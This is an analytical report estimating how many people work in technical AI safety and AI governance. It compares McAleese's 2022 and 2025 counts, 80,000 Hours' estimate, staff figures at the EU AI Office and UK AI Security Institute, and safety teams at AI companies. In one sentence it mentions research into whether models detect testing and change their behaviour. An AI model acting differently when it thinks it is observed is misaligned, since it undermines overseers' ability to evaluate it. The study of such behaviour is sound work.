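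Benjamin Todd also gave evidence for the higher figure when he answered a reader's question in the comments on his newsletter. He was "pretty confident", from knowing the organisations, that the number working on misalignment was "thousands rather than tens of thousands", and he thought many of the other main risks got less attention. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, but that they had not been published. Those estimates may be the source of "a few thousand", though the charity has not said so.

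Todd knows the field well, and his remark is useful as an upper limit. It is less useful for judging whether the number is 1,500 or 5,000, the range that matters when comparing his view with McAleese's count.

The charity's claim that the true number was probably two or three times the 1,100 figure is somewhat more believable because it goes against its incentives. Quoting only the 1,100 would have better supported its case that AI risk is neglected.

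80,000 Hours still presents the field as small by comparing it with other causes. The Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organisation has more than 8,000. These totals include support staff, such as accountants and office managers, whereas Hilton's figures for AI safety did not. 80,000 Hours has not specified whether "a few thousand" includes support staff, and the comparison depends heavily on this.

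If the number is 3,000 and all of them work directly on AI risks, Hilton's 2022 ratio of support staff would put the whole field at about 8,500 people, roughly the staff of the World Health Organisation. If the 3,000 already include support staff, the same ratio leaves only about 1,060 people working directly on the risks, almost exactly what McAleese found. The charity's estimate could therefore be about three times McAleese's or about the same, and the ratio is too uncertain to tell which.

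Comparing "a few thousand" with Hilton's 400 therefore doesn't give a valid growth rate. Besides the question of support staff, the newer figure includes people who work on AI misuse and other dangers, some of whom Hilton would have left out. It also doesn't show how the field divides between technical and governance work. Applying the 2022 range of 15% to 44% to a field of 3,000 gives about 440 to 1,300 governance workers, assuming the balance hasn't changed since then.

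## Stephen McAleese's 2025 count

In September 2025 McAleese repeated his count and found about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. Three years earlier he had found 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Like his first post, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a figure for every organisation, and readers used these figures to check the sums and dispute entries.

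### How he found and sized the organisations

McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report, to find organisations. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, also shared data with him. In reply to a commenter, McAleese said he had used Gemini only to find organisations, and had then visited their websites and estimated the staff numbers himself.

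For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, and the organisation's output and the people associated with it. The final figure was "an intuitive guess" based on this information. For AI companies, he started from research agendas and publications, and tried to include teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. He acknowledged that many other employees might spend some of their time on safety, adding a lot of effort he had not counted. Often only some of the staff at non-technical organisations work on AI safety, so he guessed the fraction.

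The 2025 entries are single numbers, without the ranges McAleese gave in 2022. If the 2025 totals were as uncertain, in proportion, as the narrower 2022 ranges, which treat errors as independent, the technical total would lie between about 440 and 815 and the non-technical total between about 410 and 745. These ranges are crude because much of the uncertainty in 2022 came from the "Other" entry, which the 2025 lists don't have.

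The 2025 count omits the category for people outside the listed organisations, which lowers its totals. In 2022 that category included 80 technical researchers. The 2025 count has separate entries for a few university groups and two individuals, but McAleese did not repeat his search for everyone else. More than 300 people used the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar by 2025, up from 45 in 2022. If about eight in 45 of them still worked outside the listed organisations, he would have missed about 53 governance researchers.

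The scope of the count also widened. In 2022 McAleese counted only work meant to reduce existential risk. When asked whether the new figures covered only misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), he replied that the technical groups worked on a range of risks, including misuse. The wider scope probably makes little difference to the total, because the groups he put under AI security, which seem most likely to work on more ordinary dangers, have only 21 FTEs between them.

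### Two versions of the totals

McAleese first gave totals of 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical FTEs on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He later changed the totals to 604 and 500. The new figures appear on LessWrong and in a later copy of the EA Forum post, so they are best treated as a correction.

McAleese lowered the technical total by 20 FTEs after a reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research sprints for newcomers, was listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The reader asked whether one row was for volunteers. McAleese said the duplicate was a mistake and replaced both rows with a single entry of 30.

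Adding up the rows in both versions gives the following:

| | First version, as stated | First version, rows added | Corrected version, as stated | Corrected version, rows added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations | 70 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| Of which active | 68 | 67 | 67 | 66 |
| Technical FTEs | 645 | 649 | 629 | 629 |
| Of which active | 620 | 624 | 604 | 604 |
| Non-technical organisations | 45 | 45 | 49 | 45 |
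| Non-technical FTEs | 489 | 489 | 500 | 489 |

The active figures leave out three groups with 25 FTEs that closed in 2024: MIRI's technical research team, the Future of Humanity Institute and a group at New York University. In the corrected version, the technical FTEs add up exactly. McAleese still reported one organisation too many, probably because he did not adjust the number after merging the rows for Apart. The table's total row still has the old figures of 70 and 645.

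The corrected non-technical total is harder to check. McAleese reported 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the table in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* still has the original 45 rows, which add up to 489. He seems to have added four organisations and a net 11 FTEs to his spreadsheet without updating the table. He had told commenters that he would add more AI companies and could lower one of the larger entries, so the net increase may combine a larger addition with a cut.

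These slips don't change the rounded figures of 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, but any analysis of individual rows has to start from 604 and 489.

### The largest entries

| Side | Organisation | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Technical | Anthropic | 40 |
| Technical | METR | 31 |
| Technical | Google DeepMind | 30 |
| Technical | Apart Research | 30 |
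| Technical | Goodfire | 29 |
| Technical | 60 other active groups | 394 |
| **Technical** | **Total** | **604** |
| Non-technical | European AI Office | 50 |
| Non-technical | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 40 |
| Non-technical | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Non-technical | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| Non-technical | CSET | 20 |
| Non-technical | Epoch AI | 20 |
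| Non-technical | Pause AI | 20 |
| Non-technical | 38 other groups | 289 |
| **Non-technical** | **Total of the printed rows** | **489** |

Three of the six largest technical groups did not exist when McAleese made his first count. According to his table, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, were founded in 2023. Goodfire, an interpretability company, was founded in 2024.

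Among the older groups, Anthropic grew from 15 to 40 and DeepMind from 20 to 30, while OpenAI fell from 20 to 15 and CHAI from 25 to 10. The drop at CHAI may not mean that anyone left, because McAleese had been willing to count its students and interns in 2022, and a member of CHAI thought the new figure was much too low.

The non-technical list changed more in the kinds of organization it includes. In 2022 it had no government bodies and few campaigners. The largest entry is now the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The office, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (ten FTEs) together account for 85 people, or 17% of the printed total. These figures are McAleese's guesses at how many people work on AI safety, not official staff figures. Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to developing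 more powerful AI systems, has 20 FTEs, twice as many as OpenAI or DeepMind has on this list.

Several organisations appear on both lists because McAleese split their staff. The UK institute has 50 technical FTEs and 25 in governance, while Epoch AI has five technical FTEs and 20 in governance. McAleese counts MIRI's ten technical researchers as inactive from 2024, when MIRI appears on the non-technical list with five people in advocacy. OpenAI and DeepMind each have ten non-technical FTEs, but Anthropic has no non-technical entry.

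### The breakdown by category

McAleese gave each organisation a single category. The active technical groups divide as follows:

| Technical category | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 3 | 29 | 5% |
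| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| Eleven smaller categories | 16 | 60 | 10% |

The three largest categories by number of organisations were miscellaneous research, language model safety and interpretability. McAleese wrote that they were also the largest by FTEs, but on that measure evaluations come third and language model safety fourth, because the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research are all large while most of the language model groups have five people or fewer.

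The categories are a poor guide to what individual researchers study. McAleese counts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability and all 15 at OpenAI under language model safety, though both companies do several kinds of safety research. The miscellaneous category is mostly experimental work that covers more than one area, such as finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or working out how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. It also includes organisations that mainly train or host researchers, such as MATS (20 FTEs) and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley (18 FTEs). McAleese did not explain whether these figures refer to the organisations' own staff or to the researchers they host, some of whom could also appear in another group's entry.

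| Non-technical category | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 46% |
| Research | 17 | 161 | 33% |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 16% |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | 4% |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 2 | 6 | 1% |

The "governance" and "research" categories are hard to separate here. McAleese put GovAI, which is largely a research centre, under governance and CSET under research. Both belong in a count of AI governance, as does most advocacy, so the number of people who work on governance in the broad sense is much closer to 489 than to 223.

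### People outside safety organisations

The most general objection came from a CHAI researcher, who thought McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". In the researcher's experience, a lot of technical safety work in universities is done by groups that do not call themselves AI safety groups, and the same was probably true elsewhere. Some employees of safety organisations also do other things, which inflates the count, but the researcher expected the omissions to outweigh this.

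McAleese agreed. In his reply in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, he called his figure a proxy for the size of the field and gave the example of someone who identifies as a language model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count would leave that person out, and he said he might add an "other" category for such cases. The CHAI researcher answered that some of the missing people worked on safety more or less full time but did not describe themselves that way. Each of them would add a whole FTE to the count, rather than the fraction a part-timer would add.

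The researcher also thought the count covered China thinly, and pointed to an institute in Beijing that describes its work as AI safety. The only technical entry that McAleese identified with a Chinese institution is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, which has ten FTEs, less than 2% of the total. The non-technical list covers China somewhat better, with entries such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association. A search that relies on English-language websites and contacts in the effective altruism movement would tend to miss Chinese groups.

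Other readers named policy groups they had expected to see, including Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. One pointed to a "gigantic literature" in the social sciences on governing AI to prevent existential risks. If that is right, the non-technical total undercounts academics, as the technical one does, since few of them would work at a listed organisation.

Omitted organisations probably matter less than uncounted staff at large institutions. Of the 66 active technical groups, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, and these 38 average 3.4. Two dozen more groups of that size would add about 80 people, or 13%. If McAleese overlooked most of the relevant staff at a few large companies or universities, the count could easily be missing more people than that.

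### Entries that readers disputed

Readers gave their own figures for three entries:

| Organisation | Side | McAleese | Reader's figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Technical | 10 | about 18 | +8 |
| Google DeepMind | Technical | 30 | 40 or more | at least +10 |
| Leverhulme Centre | Non-technical | 25 | about 6 | −19 |

The figure for CHAI is the most reliable because it comes from someone who works there and accounted for colleagues who do not work on safety. The reader who suggested 40 or more at DeepMind gave no source. Another reader was surprised that the entries for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small, and McAleese conceded that he could have underestimated them, since both companies had been growing quickly.

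The Leverhulme Centre, at Cambridge, studies many subjects in the ethics and governance of AI. An employee thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs, or about six, were relevant to the governance of very powerful AI. McAleese said he could lower the entry. In 2022, he had cut his count for the same centre from ten to four after a similar objection from Mauricio. His count rose from four to 25 between the two lists, but the employee's estimate suggests that nearly all of the increase came from a looser rule about whom to include.

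The employee expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which has 15 FTEs on the list. Counting only a quarter of its staff would lower the total by another 11. AI Now, a New York institute that studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, also has 15 and might need the same reduction. Cutting all three entries to a quarter would lower the printed total from 489 to about 448.

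The same commenter asked why McAleese had included DeepMind but not other leading companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The published lists do include OpenAI, for both technical and governance work, and Anthropic, for technical work only, but they omit xAI. McAleese promised to add more companies to the non-technical list. If Anthropic had as many governance staff as he guessed for OpenAI and DeepMind, it would add ten people.

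Readers thought both disputed technical entries were too low and the disputed non-technical entry was too high. Accepting all three corrections would bring the printed rows to about 622 technical FTEs and 470 non-technical FTEs. That gap is wider than the one McAleese found, but three entries are a small sample, and people tend to comment only when a number seems wrong. Adding the missing policy groups would bring the non-technical total back up.

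### The estimates for earlier years

McAleese also used the 2025 lists to estimate the size of the field in every year since 2010. He assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from the year the company began.

This makes the early figures much too high. The technical rows add up to 56 people for 2015 and 108 for 2016. A commenter who had been in the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then did what he would have called research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. Farquhar's staff counts for the end of 2016 total about 11 to 14 FTEs across MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, whereas McAleese's method gives 55 for MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI alone.

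Another reader argued from these revisions that the true number for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. In 2022 McAleese had estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new estimate for that year was more than 100. The reader reasoned that if he kept discovering people who had been working on safety for years, he was probably missing many in 2025 too.

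McAleese gave two reasons for the higher estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He had included more organisations, which supports the reader's point. He had also assumed that organisations started at full size, where his earlier model had them growing steadily. That change alone would have raised the early figures.

The figures for 2022 are a better test, because he counted the field that year. Under the new method, groups that had begun by 2022 had 386 FTEs, compared with the 277 he found at the time. Hiring at Anthropic and DeepMind since then explains 35 of the extra 109. But the 277 included 80 people in "Other", most of whom have no counterpart in the new list, so the organisations he listed in 2022 had only 197 people. He had evidently missed some groups or counted them only as scattered individuals. He probably missed some again in 2025, but these revisions also reflect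 hiring and the change of method, so they don't show how many.

### How the 2022 forecast did

The growth curve that McAleese fitted in 2022 gives 484 technical researchers for 2025. He counted 604, which is 25% more.

Most of the shortfall came from the curve's starting point. A curve that reaches 484 researchers in 2025 at McAleese's estimated growth rate of 28% a year has about 230 in 2022, but he had counted 277 that year. At the same rate, the field would have grown to 581 by 2025 from 277, or to 629 from his rounded figure of 300. He found 604, which is between the two.

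This agreement is partly luck, because the 2025 total does not measure quite the same thing as the forecast. The curve was based on data that included 50 Alignment Forum authors, but the 2025 count did not look for such people. If as many people worked outside the listed organisations in 2025 as in 2022, the comparable total would be about 684 and the forecast would have been 29% too low. However, the 2025 list had a wider scope, and McAleese may have found some people only because he searched more thoroughly. Both would have raised the 2025 total.

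One commenter thought the 2025 curves suggested growth was levelling off. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data did not yet include every organisation that would start that year. The five technical groups he had found that started in 2025 had 24 FTEs, compared with 83 for those that started in 2024. Some of that gap would have closed by December, and new groups are usually small and hard to find. The field would have to grow 18% a year from 604 technical researchers to reach his older forecast of 1,000 by 2028, or 11% a year to reach it by his alternative date of 2030.

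### Counts published in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a successor in 2026 that covers both technical and governance work and lists its entries. 80,000 Hours' estimate of "a few thousand" is from that year, but its method is unpublished. The closest thing to a new headcount is a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which covers only AI companies. It roughly estimates their safety staff and concludes that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries a few hundred passengers, while McAleese's entries for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta total only 90 technical FTEs. Olson counted safety-oriented roles, which may include jobs McAleese would have left out, such as moderating what users do with a chatbot. Even so, the difference adds to the evidence that his entries for the companies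 are low.

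## Staff numbers at government institutes and policy organisations

The organisations' own figures are a useful check on McAleese's 2025 guesses, especially for governments. The European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute together employ about 395 people. McAleese's two lists combined count only 135 at those two bodies and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or just over a third as many.

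These official totals are too high to replace his guesses, because they include accountants, technical researchers and people who work on robotics or medical uses of AI. How much to raise the governance total depends on which of these people it should include.

### The European AI Office

McAleese listed 50 FTEs, all non-technical, at the AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported 145 staff across six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, citing a Commission official's figures from the end of July 2026.

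The other 73 people, half the office, do something else. When the Commission was setting up the office, Eunews (2024) described units that would support research in AI and robotics, apply AI to problems such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and oversee the EU's AI strategy. The safety unit was meant to identify "systemic risks" from very capable models and find ways to test for and reduce them. A count limited to severe risks would therefore include about 38 people, compared with 145 for the whole office. McAleese's figure of 50 is much closer to 38.

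Other figures for the safety unit are similar. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the unit had over 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for what seems to be the same unit. Staff turnover could easily explain a difference of a few people.

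It is less clear that the unit belongs on the governance side. Virkkunen said that most of its staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If their jobs match their training, at least 20 of the 38 are technical workers, but McAleese has no technical entry for the office. In July, the European Commission (2026) advertised for more technology specialists to join the "scientific and technical teams" that supervise and enforce the Act. But a person's background is only a rough guide to their job. For example, a former security engineer who now writes guidance on how companies should report incidents is doing governance work.

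Most of the gap between 50 and 145 already existed when McAleese made his count. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had more than 125 staff in September 2025, so McAleese had counted at most 40% of them. The European Commission gives the same figure on a web page about the office. The page mentions technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants, but does not give the number of each.

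The office has since grown by about 16%, which is slower than the Commission intended. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, gave a target of 202 FTEs by the end of 2025. Three months later, Transformer reported a plan to recruit 35 more people by the same date, which would have brought the total to about 160. It attributed the office's difficulties to pay far below that of AI companies, hiring that takes several months, a requirement that staff be EU citizens, and pressure to balance nationalities. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people, but they had 72 in July 2026.

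Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies. These 38 are separate from the 38 people who already work in the safety team. The total should not include them yet because, as Soares explained, the Commission has only proposed the posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

### The UK AI Security Institute

McAleese counted 75 people at the UK institute, 50 technical and 25 in governance. According to Transformer, the institute said in August 2025, a month before McAleese published, that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. Growth therefore can't explain the difference. His count included a little over half of the technical staff and about a sixth of everyone else.

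A New York Times article from May 2026, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), gave the institute a much lower total of "roughly 100 employees". This number probably covers only technical staff, in which case that group has grown slightly since 2025. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, and describes its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Its homepage still gave that figure in October 2026. If the newspaper's number covered all staff, the institute would have lost 60% of them in nine months.

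The 160 or so other employees are the largest uncertainty in the governance count. Some advise ministers or work with other governments, while others recruit staff or run the offices, and the institute doesn't publish the split. Hilton's 2022 ratio of about 1.8 support staff to each person working directly on AI risk doesn't fit the institute, because it implies that only 88 of the 250 employees do direct work, fewer than the technical staff alone. If half of the 160 work on policy or strategy, which is only a guess, the institute has about 80 governance staff, more than three times McAleese's figure of 25. The true number could be anywhere from 25 to well over 100.

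Nearly all of them would count under a rule limited to severe risks, as long as the rule includes deliberate misuse of AI. The Star lists the institute's main concerns as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Its researchers also study whether models can tell when they are being tested and change how they behave. Some of the work is less directly related to severe risks, such as a study of how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions. McAleese's 2022 definition covered only existential risk, so a strict version of it might exclude that study.

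These figures could soon be out of date. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute an extra £120 million in October 2026. The institute's existing budget is £66 million a year. Three months before that promise, the government had decided to disband the institute's parent department. Computer Weekly reported that one member worried in a House of Lords debate that the reorganisation would take a year, and asked for assurances that the institute would keep up its momentum.

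### The US centre and institutes elsewhere

The American body, where McAleese counted ten people, has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. On its careers page, NIST describes the centre's teams as small but gives no staff numbers.

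The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If it spent as much per employee as the UK institute, it would have about 30 staff. This estimate is very rough because the UK budget also pays for research grants. The US centre has also lost staff, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director.

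McAleese put all ten people under governance, which may be the wrong category even if ten is the right number. NIST advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" whose duties include developing new ways to evaluate AI, building technical infrastructure, tracking threats to national security and writing briefings, so that one job combines technical and governance work.

McAleese also left out several governments. According to The Star, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to the British one. Australia's opened only in 2026, and McAleese's list includes two Chinese bodies that may do comparable work, but it has nothing for the other five countries. If each of those five institutes had ten relevant people, as he guessed for the United States, they would add 50 to his total.

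### Think tanks, research centres and campaign groups

Government bodies and AI companies employ 105 of the 489 people on McAleese's printed list. The other 384 work at 40 organisations, most of them think tanks, university centres and campaign groups. Their staff pages rarely show who works on severe risks and who works on AI policy in general, so the best evidence comes from people who know the organisations well.

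GovAI is the largest, with 40 FTEs. It was set up to study the governance of advanced AI, so narrow and broad counting rules would give it about the same number. An error of ten people in its count would change the governance total by only 2%.

CSET's safety staff are harder to count because it studies security and emerging technology in general. Mauricio would have cut McAleese's 2022 entry from ten people to about four. Applying the same proportion to the 20 FTEs in the 2025 entry gives eight people who work on severe risks. Including the wider group that McAleese described in 2022 gives 25 to 35, though CSET may have grown since then.

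An employee of the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge thought only a quarter of its 25 FTEs, about six, were relevant to very powerful AI. The employee said many of those six belong to a programme that mainly builds tests and benchmarks for AI systems and uses the results to advise policymakers, so some of them arguably do technical work.

Some well-known American groups are missing from the list altogether:

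- RAND, a large research institute with a long history of defence work, has staff who study AI policy.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a think tank concerned with advanced AI.
- The Institute for Law & AI studies the legal questions that advanced AI raises.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies on AI policy.

Most of the researchers at the second and third of these organisations would count under both rules. RAND and Americans for Responsible Innovation also work on less extreme risks, so only some of their AI staff would count under a narrow rule. The average organisation on McAleese's list has 11 FTEs, so four more of that size would add about 44 people. If all four were as large as GovAI, they would add 160.

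### The narrow and broad totals

The table below applies both rules to McAleese's printed list. The narrow rule includes only people who work on severe risks, and the broad rule includes everyone who works on AI policy. The table keeps his entry where there is no better figure. The UK row assumes that half of the institute's non-technical staff work on policy or strategy. The narrow figures for Ada Lovelace and AI Now assume a one-quarter share, as at the Leverhulme Centre.

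| Organisation | McAleese's entry | Best available staff figure | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 50 | 145, of whom 38 in AI safety (official, July 2026) | 38 | 145 |
| UK AI Security Institute, non-technical | 25 | About 160 (official, August 2025) | 80 | 80 |
| US centre | 10 | No official number | 10 | 10 |
| CSET | 20 | 25–35 (McAleese, 2022) | 8 | 30 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 25 | About 6 on very powerful AI (employee, 2025) | 6 | 25 |
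| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 | – | 4 | 15 |
| AI Now Institute | 15 | – | 4 | 15 |
| 38 other organisations | 329 | – | 329 | 329 |
| **Total** | **489** | | **479** | **649** |

The narrow rule lowers the total by only ten, or 2%, because the extra policy staff it counts at the UK institute almost offset its lower counts elsewhere. The broad rule raises the total by 160, or 33%. It also raises the three government bodies' share of the governance total to 36%, from 17% in McAleese's count.

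Both totals depend heavily on the guess about the UK institute, which affects the narrow total more than anything else in the table. Using McAleese's original figure of 25 people lowers the totals to 424 and 594. Counting all 160 non-technical employees, including support staff, raises them to 559 and 729.

The AI Office affects the broad total nearly as much. Its 145 staff include administrative assistants and people who promote robotics research, whose work is hardly AI governance even on a generous definition. Counting only the Office's safety and compliance teams would lower the broad total from 649 to 576. Adding the four missing American groups at average size and the five missing national institutes at ten people each would instead raise it from 649 to about 743. Even that figure leaves out civil servants in ordinary ministries and staff at the national authorities that help to enforce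 the AI Act, so it is far from a complete count of people who work on AI policy.

Replacing McAleese's 50 technical staff at the UK institute with the official figure of 90 also raises the technical total from 604 to 644. Moving 20 people from the AI Office's safety unit from the governance count to the technical count would raise it further to 664, and would lower the narrow and broad governance totals to 459 and 629.

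## Safety researchers at AI companies and universities

McAleese's 2025 count is least reliable for technical researchers at universities and at AI companies, which rarely publish the size of their safety teams. He probably missed a few hundred technical people, though the evidence is consistent with any number from about 70 to 800.

### Safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026 has the most detailed outside figures. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, she counted about 373 people who worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about 3.4% worked full-time on safety.

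| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Bloomberg column, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170 with DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | about 170 with Anthropic |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| **Total** | **85** | **about 373** |

The 170 is what remains after subtracting OpenAI and xAI from the total.

Most of the disagreement is about OpenAI, where the column's figure is 13 times McAleese's. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. As Mentat points out, the column doesn't define "safety", which could cover policy and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) as well as alignment research. Still, McAleese's 15 looks low even for alignment researchers, because another list included about 30 of them at OpenAI in 2022.

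The gap is smaller at Anthropic and DeepMind, with 170 people compared with McAleese's 70. If the reader who thought DeepMind had 40 or more was right, that would explain at least ten of the 100 additional people. Some of the others may have joined after September 2025. Anthropic has grown very quickly. *Anthropic Org Chart* (Palazzolo, 2026) put it at around 3,000 employees in May, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 5,000 in November.

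Those totals aren't enough to work out the size of the safety team. State of AI found that 42% of Anthropic's staff worked on long-term alignment in 2021, but the same share of 5,000 would be 2,100 people, several times the column's count for all four companies. McAleese's 40 would be just over 1% of the 3,000 employees in May.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing resources. Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If half of 3,000 employees worked on research and development, and safety staff used as much computing power each as their colleagues,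 the safety team would have 90 people. Both assumptions are guesses. Interpretability researchers who study small models might use much less computing power than average, which would make the team larger.

McAleese's omission of xAI hardly affects his count, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. His omission of Chinese companies could matter more. The index reports that Alibaba Cloud's Qwen model team and security team both do safety work, and that Z.ai builds some safety research into its products.

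### Research teams and safeguard engineers

Even someone with a company's staff records would have to decide which employees to count as working on safety. MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that leading AI companies separate safety research, which tests new ideas, from the engineering that turns those ideas into working safety measures in customer products.

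For example, a researcher might find a pattern inside a model that appears when someone asks it for help with a biological weapon. An engineer then has to build a filter based on that pattern without blocking biology students or making the model worse at following instructions. McAleese would count the researcher but would probably miss the engineer, who may publish nothing and whose job title may not include "safety".

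According to MATS Research, companies mostly fill these engineering jobs with existing employees because the work requires knowledge of the company's systems. This makes the engineers hard for outsiders to find, and a company can move people in and out of safety work without advertising a job.

Whether to count these engineers depends on the purpose of the count. They work directly on making AI systems safe, which fits the usual definition of technical AI safety. But a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers has little to do with catastrophic risk, and the same engineer might work on that one week and on safeguards against biological weapons the next. A count of full-time safety staff would also leave out engineers who work on safety part-time. If 200 engineers at a company each spent a tenth of their time on severe risks, they would add 20 FTEs, more than McAleese's whole figure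 for OpenAI.

Company policy teams are hard to classify because some of their staff also work against stricter regulation. A lobbyist who tries to weaken a safety bill works on AI governance in the broad sense, but it would be odd to include that person in a count of people trying to make AI safe. The Future of Life Institute advised both OpenAI and DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. McAleese listed ten non-technical FTEs each at OpenAI and DeepMind and none at Anthropic, and no better staff figures are available for these companies.

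### How a count from publications works

McAleese's technical list has 16 active university entries with 131 FTEs, or 22% of the total. They range from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs, to a single professor, Roman Yampolskiy. McAleese could find these groups because they present themselves as working on safety. Counting from publications can also find academics who do safety research without presenting themselves that way.

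The first step is to choose a set of journals or conferences and classify each paper by its title and abstract. The next is to list everyone who wrote the safety papers, merging people who appear more than once. This gives a headcount. To convert papers into FTEs, one can use:

FTEs = P × A × T

The number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on safety papers in a year is the number of papers, times the average number of authors per paper, times the average share of a working year that each author spends on each paper. If 100 papers have five authors each, and every author spends a tenth of a year on each paper, the work comes to 50 FTEs, although as many as 500 people wrote the papers. No database records how much time authors spend on each paper, and doubling that share doubles the estimate.

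*How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides the newest figures for P. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026. The model identified 2,328 as AI safety papers, including 744 in 2025, and separated them from papers on general capabilities, on ethics and fairness, and on reliability and truthfulness. The study did not count how many people wrote the safety papers.

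They also searched the papers for links to any safety organisation, training programme or funder on a list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers they could retrieve (16%) had such a link, compared with five of nine in 2019. They estimated that they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would only raise the 2026 share to about 17%.

This is good evidence for a CHAI researcher's objection that McAleese overlooked people outside safety organisations. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is an example. The researchers credited it with leading 46 safety papers, more than any other organisation except MATS, though they warned that they had credited papers to Mila generously. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has no entry for Mila, but it lists one Mila member, David Krueger, under Cambridge with a group of 15.

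However, the classification is broader than McAleese's definition. About a third of the safety papers concern adversarial robustness, red-teaming or safeguards. These subjects matter for severe risks, but also for ordinary product security, such as stopping customers from tricking a shopping assistant into giving discounts. The researchers considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but decided against it because language models judged this poorly.

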